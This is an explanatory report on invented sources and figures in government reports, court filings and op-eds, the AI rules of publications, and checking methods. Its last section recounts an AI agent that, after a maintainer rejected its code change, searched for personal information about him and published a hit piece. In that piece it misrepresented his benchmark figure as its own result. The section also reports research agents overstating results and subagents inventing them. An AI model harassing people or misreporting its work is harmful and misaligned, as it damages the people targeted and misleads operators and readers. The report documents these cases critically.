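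Government departments have also published invented sources under their own names. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, mentions garbled or fabricated footnotes in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". Bad formatting can break a link or scramble a list of authors, but it doesn't explain a citation to a study that nobody carried out. GPTZero rejects the same defence in KPMG's case.

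*The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), by the small fact-checking outlet Crosscheck, reports that a federal judge found nonexistent citations behind the US health department's policy on teenage pregnancy. Crosscheck observes that they appeared where the law required evidence and the department had none. Tollbridge's 31% is in the pitch for the same reason. An editor short of time could therefore start by checking the sentence that matters most to the argument and for which the organisation has the least evidence.

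In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in the journal about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch reported in *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) that at least nine of the 31 references named nonexistent articles, the wrong journals or the wrong authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

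The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors to explain the references. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that their answers did not resolve the concerns, and the publisher retracted the editorial on 12 November. References that combine real names with false titles are typical of language models, but they don't prove that the authors used one. A publisher doesn't need such proof to retract an article whose sources can't be verified. Searching for the 31 titles would have taken perhaps an hour. Each of the three authors may have assumed that another had checked the list, though this is speculation.

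*CJR* mentions a book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin in which an occasional citation appeared to have "ChatGPT" in its web address. This suggests that ChatGPT supplied the link, but it doesn't show whether a person then read the page or who wrote the sentence that cites it.

### Court filings

Legal briefs are written to persuade, and they go straight to an opponent with every reason to look for mistakes, so courts have produced the largest public record of invented sources. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

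Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has tracked such decisions since April 2025. The database held 2,334 cases worldwide when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists 2,334 decisions, not all of which imposed sanctions. In most, a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but in a few, AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. Only 117 named an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, though some named research products made for lawyers. Most of the rest recorded the tool as "implied" or "unidentified", so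 the evidence of AI use is often indirect.

Courts imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 of the 587 entries, and 158 listed a penalty or an award of legal fees. The median amount was $3,000, but the range is very wide. The Maine order in the table comes from Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), the New York one from Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, and the others from Vaquill's summary:

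| Case | Consequence for the lawyers |
|---|---|
| Federal court in Maine, May 2026 | A course on generative AI, and new procedures at the firm |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
| *People v. Crabill*, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
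| Federal court in New York | An order that ended the case, then nearly $39,000 in payments to opposing lawyers |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 |

The largest penalty came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that three briefs filed over five months contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge called the case a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal.

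Sanctions depend on more than the number of fakes. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists other factors, including whether the lawyer admitted the error promptly and whether they kept filing fakes after a warning. The judges in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that candour might have brought a lighter sanction. Crabill found the mistake before the hearing but didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern.

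Corrections often fail because people fix the reference but not the claim it supported. In the winery case, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that had depended on them. The court treated this as a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a November 2026 Delaware decision, *Leiske v. Kidd*, involving a brief that cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When a lawyer learned of the problem, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

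Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and that over 200 of the firm's staff had taken training on AI, which its written policy also covered. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, but the court did not penalize the firm. Policies and training probably help, but neither Ars Technica's rule nor this firm's programme removed the need to open the source.

Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, corrected a brief that cited fake cases, but the corrected version contained more fake cases, according to Masnick (2026), who is openly hostile to the group. Whoever prepares a correction should check the whole document again, since one invented source suggests that nobody checked the others.

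New court cases may be appearing more slowly. Robert reports Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which would fit Queen and Zou's finding that the newest assistants rarely invent references.

The decline is probably smaller than it appears from these counts, because Charlotin is still adding older decisions. Between 10 October and 23 November, the database grew by 150 cases. If the quarterly counts are based on decision dates, no more than 117 of those can be from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be older. Courts also rule some time after a brief is filed, so the 2026 decisions partly reflect the assistants available in 2025. Fewer fake cases doesn't necessarily mean better briefs, either. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest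 models sometimes relied on decisions that had since been set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up.

### Which cases become public

A list of known cases like these can't show how likely such errors are, because it leaves out the total number of cases in which they could have occurred. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* tries to estimate the rate for courts. It compares 955 US entries from an earlier version of Charlotin's database with about 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which gives roughly one documented case in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, rightly adds that this counts only the errors somebody caught.

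The 40 million cases are also the wrong denominator for someone about to sign an AI-drafted brief, because they include every case in which nobody used AI and many that ended without a brief worth checking. That person needs to know what share of AI-drafted briefs contain an invention, but nobody knows how many AI-drafted briefs there are. Charlotin doesn't think there are many hallucination cases, all things considered. That can be true of the courts as a whole even if the risk in an unchecked draft from a free assistant is high.

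Reported cases outside the courts also over-represent well-known people and firms. Suppose that 100 famous writers and 10,000 unknown ones publish one text each, and 2% of the texts in each group contain an invention, which makes 2 texts by famous writers and 200 by unknown ones. If someone exposes half of the famous writers' affected texts and one in 200 of the others, the public hears of one case from each group. Famous writers would then account for half of the reported cases but only about 1% of the affected texts.

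The real proportions are unknown, but the best audit of published papers suggests the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues found invented references most often among small teams and authors early in their careers, who rarely make the news. They also found that invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent. Prominent people may be more likely to find their names on something they never wrote, and they have readers when they complain. Shambaugh could correct Ars Technica on his own blog, and the *CJR* columnist could write in a magazine.

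An ironic case is probably also more likely to become news. Rosenbaum's book was about truth, Vandermeersch's job included studying the responsible use of AI, and the articles from Ars Technica and KPMG were both about AI agents. Writers on these subjects may use AI more than others do, but a false quotation in a gardening book would also have been less likely to reach a front page. Consulting firms appear so often partly because GPTZero has been using an automated system to search for faulty reports, and each one it finds helps advertise GPTZero's product.

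The cases provide even less evidence about which checks work, because an editor who deletes a fake reference doesn't make the news. Five rounds of editing missed 26 quotations in Rosenbaum's book. Rosenbaum says plenty of other errors were caught along the way, but there is no count of those to compare with the 26.

The largest gap in these cases is invented statistics. None turned mainly on a made-up measurement of an organisation's own results. The closest is the KPMG report's claim, attributed to "KPMG research", that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. GPTZero thought this suspicious because KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71%. Without that second number, GPTZero could not have raised the question. Both numbers could be genuine, though, because the survey's wording was "a top investment priority", and fewer people would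 call AI their top priority than one of several.

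## What publications require of writers who use AI

If Tollbridge's director turned the pitch into an opinion piece for a newspaper, it would be subject to newer rules on AI, which are mostly about who wrote the words, and older rules on evidence, which are about where the facts came from. The older rules are more likely to catch the invented 43%, because the figure is false whether the director or the AI wrote the sentence.

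### Opinion pages

Some newspapers ban submissions written with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Opinion submission guidelines* exclude anything written "by or with the assistance of" AI programs. Education Week's *Opinion Submission Guidelines* allow generative AI for writing or research only if the author tells the editors beforehand.

The New York Times forbids AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. The Washington Post has guest writers confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software", which, read literally, would rule out spellcheckers.

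The Wall Street Journal is more tolerant of AI use by outside contributors than by its own opinion writers. In August 2026 it ran an op-ed on the bond market by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who told a reporter "of course I used AI" (NOTUS, *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, defended the piece in a column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). Gigot doesn't let the Journal's own opinion writers draft with AI, but he argues that outside contributors aren't professional writers and that what matters is the argument the author "makes and stands behind".

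The journalism site Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 US newspapers about AI-written op-eds, and none of those who replied would accept them, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Abu-Fadel edited that summary from an AI draft. The Los Angeles Times lets contributors use AI for research and reporting but not to generate text. USA Today allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks.

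Tollbridge's director could ask a chatbot for statistics on school leavers and put the invented 43% into a piece they wrote entirely themselves without breaking the Los Angeles Times rule on AI. Education Week's rule would at least require the director to mention the chatbot.

*New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, the newspaper's guide for contributors, requires the writer of an accepted essay to supply an annotated copy that lists the sources for each factual assertion. Staff then check the facts and whether the methods behind the data are sound. They prefer a research paper to a news story about it, and they cut any fact they can't verify. The writer still bears "the ultimate responsibility" for accuracy, and the *Times* takes past errors into account when it considers the writer's later work.

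Tollbridge's director would get stuck on the first sentence of the annotated copy, because there is nothing to list beside the 43%.

Other papers ask for less. The Inquirer asks for links to sources, partly because they speed up fact-checking. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asks for two or three links per piece, so most of the figures in an op-ed full of statistics could have no link. The Washington Examiner (2026) doesn't mention AI in the guidelines it updated in April, but it tells writers to check their claims, link to the evidence and prove who they are.

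### News sites

News organisations need rules for their own reporters as well as for outside contributors. Kansas Reflector's *Our pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026) quotes the policy its parent company, States Newsroom, released in May. The company doesn't publish stories or commentaries generated by AI. Reporters may use AI, case by case, to transcribe interviews, analyse data, brainstorm and review long documents. Clay Wirestone, the Reflector's opinion editor, adds that reporters should verify transcribed quotations and double-check the data analysis.

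That last duty is probably the most important. Peter Vandermeersch's false quotations came from trusting AI summaries of reports, and a ban on AI-written stories doesn't prevent that mistake. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a similar one at The New York Times, which in 2026 presented an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as his own words.

The Cleveland Plain Dealer has AI draft some of its news articles. SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human* reports that each of these articles carries a reporter's name, the words "Advance Local Express Desk" and a note that staff reviewed the text. The trade site Learning News also lets contributors draft news with AI, but its *Editorial guidance on AI-assisted content* requires that all facts, claims and sources be verified.

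According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392*, Ars Technica has published an explanation of how it does and doesn't use generative AI, which its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, promised readers after the site published the false quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh.

A newsroom with no AI policy can adapt the *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) from Poynter, an American journalism institute. The template makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, but commits them only to "strive to verify" what AI produced. It also allows for chatbots that answer readers without anyone checking the answers first. A newsroom worried about invented figures should probably cut that clause.

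### Preprint servers and journals

arXiv doesn't forbid AI but holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. In May 2026 it announced a penalty for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a language model's output, such as hallucinated references or leftover remarks from the chatbot. According to the announcement, as quoted by FlowingData (2026), arXiv bans the authors for one year and after that takes their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The Next Web credits the announcement to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, and calls the penalty the first formal one of its kind at a major preprint platform.

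arXiv's rule punishes failing to check, which authors can always avoid. An author may honestly not know that a reference is fake, but does know whether anyone opened it. The high standard of proof should protect people who merely got a page number wrong.

Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban.

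Journals can retract an article, as Taylor & Francis did with the editorial whose authors couldn't account for their references. A rule that depends on recognising AI prose is harder for them to apply. Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) collects editors' comments on a publisher's draft policy. One editor objected to penalising peer reviewers "suspected of using" AI and wanted the wording changed to "found to be using". Another asked how editors could determine where any text came from, and mentioned that a machine had written part of the comment.

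| Outlet | May AI write the text? | What the writer must supply | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, guest essays | No | A source for every factual assertion | Permanent corrections, and errors count against later work |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | No | Links to sources | Rejection |
| Education Week | Only if editors know beforehand | Support for factual claims | None listed |
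| Washington Examiner | No rule | Links to sources, proof of identity | None listed |
| arXiv | Yes | Nothing extra, but authors answer for all the contents | One-year ban, then peer review first |

Conferences, funders and pitch competitions set their own rules on AI use, so an applicant should read the current call or grant guidance. Even if a funder's guidance doesn't mention AI, Tollbridge is still responsible for its claims, and an annotated copy of the pitch would help if the funder asked about a figure.

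### How much AI text gets published

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of newspapers. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing, or about 9% in all. That share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

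They also tested 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The share that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged 4.56% of the three papers' opinion pieces but 0.71% of their other articles. Most authors with flagged pieces were occasional guests, while veteran columnists had almost none.

Two of the study's co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report, so Pangram's accuracy needs separate evidence, and the study provides some. Pangram flagged five (0.10%) of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with a chatbot. At that rate, about 3% of the flags on the 2025 opinion pieces would be false alarms. GPTZero's detector agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human-written, but on only 78.4% of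 those it labeled AI-generated.

The old articles can't show how Pangram scores a person's essay that a chatbot has tidied up, and about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed. Albergotti gives the example of a guest column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, which Pangram scored as 100% AI. Schnell said that the essay came from his own thinking and that he then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. The score can't show how much of the argument was Schnell's or whether the facts were right.

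Albergotti's own count covers 310 guest pieces that the same three papers published in the month to late August 2026. Pangram labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, about 16% in total. This isn't directly comparable with the 4.56%, which includes staff columnists. More than half of the 50 appeared in papers that forbid AI writing: 12 in the New York Times and 17 in the Washington Post. The other 21 were in the more tolerant Journal. The bans clearly don't end AI use, but the count can't show whether they reduce it, because Albergotti doesn't give the number of guest pieces in each paper.

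Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy and two prohibited AI. The later conference version, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), reports a similar rate, with five disclosures in 100 flagged articles.

The researchers also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. AI may not explain the whole gap, because the flagged articles came more often from small papers, which probably have fewer editors to catch mistakes. The 41% figure covers only articles that Pangram labelled as entirely AI-generated,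 so it shouldn't be applied to the mixed pieces that dominate opinion pages.

### What happens to writers who are caught

Crikey, an Australian news site, took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT in editing, which Crikey's policy forbade. The Sydney Morning Herald withdrew a piece by an academic who acknowledged that AI had helped her write it. In Tobitt's account, both publications acted because the writers had used AI, not because they had made errors.

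The Financial Times kept a guest column online but added a note that its author, a Harvard professor, had broken the rules by using AI to shorten it. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, asks whether it makes sense to forbid someone to condense their own work. The AI-shortened version may lose the date or population that a figure depends on, but the writer can compare it with the original, so a check seems more proportionate than a ban.

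The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the byline of someone who didn't exist. The outlet said the writer hadn't seemed suspicious until an invoice arrived under a different name. Wired had caught a purported freelancer called Margaux Blanchard the same way in 2025. This check doesn't work when contributors aren't paid. Education Week, for example, doesn't usually pay for opinion essays, so a fake columnist there would probably never send an invoice. The Washington Examiner requires proof of identity with each submission, which is a much better safeguard than relying on invoices.

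Many editors rely on AI detectors but don't trust them much. The Denver Post screens letters and columns with Grammarly's detector, but its opinion editor told Nieman Lab she was certain that some AI-written material had got through. The editor of the San Mateo Daily Journal, which bans AI-assisted submissions, runs them through several detectors. The East Hampton Star's *Mast Head AI Honor System* explains that detectors can disagree, and that one may score a text as 100% AI and another as 30%.

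### A ban or disclosure

*The American Conservative's AI Writing Policy* (Mills and Russo, 2026) bans AI-generated prose from the magazine. Mills and Russo argue that journalists can be responsible for an entire article only if they write all of it, including background that seems like padding, because looking up a routine detail sometimes overturns the whole story. A writer who lets an assistant fill in the background would miss such a detail. The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026) adds a reason specific to student newspapers, whose staff learn by struggling with the writing.

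The argument about background is a point in favour of accuracy. But Mills and Russo's ban covers prose, and they accept that AI has uses in research. A writer can therefore take a figure from a chatbot and report it in their own words, which would pass an AI detector.

Defenders of AI-assisted op-eds compare them with ghostwriting. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, dislikes AI commentary but concedes that many op-eds, like politicians' speeches, are not the work of the person credited. Helen Jung of the Oregonian finds it hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their prose with AI while letting communications staff write for executives. She would still bar AI from producing the argument or the draft.

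Comparing AI to a speechwriter is fair for authorship but weaker for figures. A speechwriter who puts 31% in a draft can usually say where it came from, and risks losing the job if it was made up. Gigot's test, whether the argument is really the author's own, doesn't help with figures either. Tollbridge's director sincerely believes that the classes work, so the argument passes the test even though the 31% is invented.

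A ban also gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI. According to To Vima's summary of Gigot's column, Gigot thinks Druckenmiller's real offence was admitting that he used it. If an honest answer gets a piece rejected, fewer writers will give one, and editors will lose information that would help them decide what to check. A publication whose readers want human writing may reasonably accept that loss, but one that mainly wants correct figures does better to ask about AI use and not reject a piece because of the answer.

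### Whether disclosure helps accuracy

The obvious objection to a disclosure rule is that disclosure doesn't correct errors. If Tollbridge's op-ed ended with "The author used an AI assistant", the 31% figure would still be false. The note might even make things worse if the editor treated it as a substitute for checking.

The note is little help to readers either. Russell and colleagues cite survey evidence that 56% of Americans would have less confidence in a news article if they knew an AI had written it. Those readers would trust the true figures less as well as the false ones. Russell and colleagues also cite research by Gallegos and colleagues in which labeling a text as AI-written often failed to make it less persuasive. A reader may therefore trust the article less and still believe the 31% figure.

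This objection is right about notes to readers, at least on accuracy, but readers may want the notes anyway. In *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026), Alex Mahadevan, who runs Poynter's media literacy project, argues that the Journal should have disclosed Druckenmiller's use of AI because audiences want to know what they are reading.

Disclosure to an editor before publication is more useful because the editor can still act on it. Suppose an opinion desk receives 100 pieces a month, 20 of them written by AI, and has time to check 20. If the rates in Russell and colleagues' hand check applied, about 8 of the AI-written pieces and 4 of the other 80 would contain a hallucinated claim.

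- Checking 20 pieces at random would catch two or three of the 12 faulty ones.
- Checking the 20 AI-written pieces, if every author disclosed, would catch about eight.
- If only 3.5% of the authors disclosed, the desk would be back to two or three.

The reply to the objection therefore depends on writers answering honestly. They may be more open with an editor than in print, where Russell and colleagues found few disclosures of AI use, but nobody seems to have measured this.

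Gigot doubts that disclosure means much in practice and asks whether papers would have to question every contributor about how they used a chatbot. A short form would cover most of those questions. Russell and colleagues propose that contributors state their AI use when they submit, and The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* already asks writers to note prominent AI-generated material and explain how they used it. For accuracy, the most useful question is whether an AI tool supplied any figure, quotation or source in the piece.

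### Proof of sources

An annotated copy works even when the writer lies about using AI or doesn't know what the assistant made up. It also covers human mistakes, which a rule about AI does not. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in 5% of the human-written articles, so even a perfectly enforced ban on AI wouldn't have removed all such claims.

An assistant can also write the annotations, and it may cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Tollbridge's sentence about Walters and Wilder would satisfy any rule that requires only a link. Annotations should therefore quote the supporting passage or give its page number so the editor can find it quickly, and someone still has to open at least some of the sources to check them.

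The other weakness is that most outlets, unlike the Times, can't assign staff to check each essay. Civil Beat's *What to expect when you submit a Community Voice* (2024) tells contributors that the Hawaii news site doesn't have the capacity to fact-check every piece and asks for documentation "if necessary". Even so, requiring the annotated copy moves much of the work to the writer, who is better placed to do it. A writer who has the sources can list them in half an hour, and making the list will reveal any missing sources before the editor finds out.

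### Trust or spot checks

An editor who can't check everything can check a sample. If a piece makes n checkable claims, k of them are invented, and the editor checks m at random, the chance of finding at least one invention is

1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m claims from n. For a piece with 12 claims:

| Invented claims | Editor checks 3 | Editor checks 6 |
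|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 75% | 97% |

Checking three claims will usually expose a draft full of inventions, but it will miss a lone invented claim three times out of four. Sampling is therefore best used to decide which pieces need a full check. If a sampled claim turns out to be invented, the editor should check every claim or send the piece back.

The editor can choose some of the sample deliberately and the rest at random. In Tollbridge's op-ed, the sample should always include the 31% figure, because the argument depends on it. Choosing the other claims at random keeps writers from guessing which ones are safe to leave unchecked.

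Trusting writers without checking their work takes the least effort. This works reasonably well with contributors whose earlier figures have proved accurate, but badly with new ones, because fluent prose and a plausible biography no longer show that anyone did the research.

### Checklist for a writer

1. Read the publication's current AI rule. If it isn't clear whether research, shortening or grammar fixes count, ask the editor.
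2. Keep a note of what the assistant did, and disclose it if the publication asks. If it bans that use, send the piece elsewhere or write a new one.
3. Make an annotated copy with a source and the supporting passage beside every figure, quotation and study.
4. Open each source yourself. An assistant's summary of it doesn't count.
5. For your own organisation's results, attach the data and the calculation.
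6. Cut any claim that has nothing beside it, however well it reads.
7. After the last edit, compare every number and quotation with the annotated copy again.

### Checklist for an editor

1. Publish a rule that deals separately with research, drafting, shortening and grammar.
2. Ask every contributor whether an AI tool supplied any figure, quotation or source.
3. Confirm a new contributor's identity before publication, whether or not you are paying them.
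4. Require an annotated copy before you start editing.
5. Check the claim that the argument depends on most, any result about the author's own organisation, and a few others at random.
6. If one source or figure turns out to be invented, check the whole piece or reject it.
7. Treat a detector's flag as a reason to ask the writer questions, never as proof.
8. Check the figures and quotations once more in the final version, including the headline and any text your own staff added.

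## Who answers for the figures when an AI agent promotes its own project

Newspapers and journals write their rules for people who submit text. When an AI agent works with little supervision, there may be no such person. The agent can do the work, keep the only records, write the announcement and publish it from its own account. The operator, whoever started the agent and gave it its accounts and goals, may know no more about the results than readers do.

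Tollbridge's 31% was easy to expose because the director could open a register that a person had filled in. If an agent had run the test, stored the scores and written the pitch, the director could have checked the figure only against the agent's own records.

### The rejected code change

In February 2026 an agent posting as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer whom Ars Technica later misquoted, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this was routine because the project requires a human who understands any new code.

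The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It claimed that the proposal had "threatened him" and that he had acted out of insecurity. The agent had no evidence for either claim, since a record of someone's code doesn't show why they turned down someone else's. Shambaugh also says the post presented hallucinated details as fact, though he doesn't list them.

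For anyone checking an agent's claims, the most useful detail here is a real number that the agent presented as its own result. In its second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent gives "36% speedup" as the result of its work and complains that Shambaugh's own 25% speed-up was accepted while "my 36% speedup" was not. But its original proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, credits the figure to benchmarks in the project's description of the task. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh says that he discovered the improvement, wrote that description and ran the benchmarks himself, so the agent was using his own measurement to attack him.

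The proposal reported a 36% gain in one case and a 24% gain in another, but the second post mentioned only the 36%. That figure was the time saved on one small operation, which went from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. The operation would have to run about 134,000 times to save one second. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, and would not have accepted the change anyway.

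A fact-checker who asked only whether the 36% had a source would have passed it. But the post, which followed the proposal within about a day, left out whose figure it was, the less flattering figure that had accompanied it, and its scale.

The post persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The estimate is informal and comes from the person attacked, but it's plausible because readers of the blog saw only the agent's version.

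### What the operator did

For the first few days nobody knew whether a person had told the agent to attack. In his third post, Shambaugh plots the account's activity and finds that it published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work, day and night. This is good evidence that software was doing the posting, but weaker evidence that no one had suggested the post, since a person could have sent an instruction at any point during that stretch. 404 Media also had reason for caution, because it had found a lot of human activity presented as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

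The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator gave very little guidance, typically sending messages such as "What code did you fix?", "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." The operator claims not to have asked for the attack or read it before it appeared, and Shambaugh believes this.

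The operator is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part, so their account may not be reliable. If it is accurate, they gave the agent a blog and asked it for updates, which they didn't read before they were posted. OpenClaw agents follow a personality file written in plain English. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The published file contains no instruction to check that it is right before it posts. The only rule about conduct was "Don't be an asshole", with a ban on leaking private information.

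The agent kept running for six days after the attack went online. By then the agent had told the operator about the negative response, and the operator, by their own account, had replied, "You should act more professional." So even if the operator couldn't have foreseen the attack, leaving the post up and the agent running was a separate decision, made with much better information.

### Research agents that write up their own results

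One hostile post can't show how often agents misreport their work. Two tests from 2026 give a better indication, because outside researchers could compare what an agent reported with what it had achieved.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model must invent a machine-learning technique that does as well as one from a recent paper the model has never seen. The human technique in this round was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique.

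The write-ups made these results sound better than they were, and Owen and Bye's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A write-up can easily exaggerate a small gain without changing any figures. Suppose the human technique raises a score from 50 to 70. An agent with 15% of that gain reaches 53, and one with 2% reaches 50.4. Both could truthfully report an improvement, but it would be false to say that either rivals the human technique. A reader who has never seen the 70 can't tell how far short they fall.

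The 2% may be weaker evidence about Fable 5 than it seems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which could have held it back in this test too.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the other test, with more reassuring results about honesty. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and people who had written those papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, the same software MJ Rathbun used. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate money for experiments. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both of their papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

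The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the experiments failed. In one run, a second experiment seemed to reverse a disappointing finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, on different software, also ended in a negative result. Before the experiments, 7 of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to cherry-pick.

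Even honest experiments led to overstated claims. One agent tried to build a detector that warns when a model's incoming data has changed. None of the signals it tried worked, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In its own final review, the agent had already objected that failure with six hand-designed statistics proves very little. When reviewers criticised the substance of a paper, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed the claim without fixing the experiment.

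The agents also gave too much weight to praise. The most lenient of their several AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that verdict in their final reports as important context, although their own review subagent never recommended acceptance. In a launch announcement, the same practice would produce the claim that "independent reviewers recommended publication", when only one of several had.

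An agent can hand part of its work to subagents, and Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five before the final draft, but it had specific instructions to double-check the subagents' work. An operator who leaves out that instruction might not get the same outcome.

The agents overstated their results in Epoch's test but mostly reported failure in Kirgis and colleagues' test. The tasks, models and supervision all differed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents knew that reviewers would grade their papers, could consult a critical reviewer and kept a research log. This supervision could account for much of the difference, but neither test varied it to find out. Two research questions are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team openly doubt that AI will soon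 improve itself without limit, but that should have made them quicker to find cheating, if anything, so I take its absence seriously.

### Who could have known, checked and gained

Several parties had some part in the 36% claim and the attack that went with it. Asking who could have known that the posts were unsound, who could have checked them and who stood to gain gives a rough division:

| Party | Could have known | Could have checked | Stood to gain |
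|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, by reading the posts | Yes, by holding them for approval | An interesting experiment, and accepted code if it worked |
| Companies behind the models | Only in part | Not these posts, but they could test for the behaviour | Fees, where the model was a paid one |
| Makers of OpenClaw | Not about these posts | They could have required approval by default | More users |
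| GitHub, which hosted the blog | Only once someone complained | Hardly, before publication | Very little |
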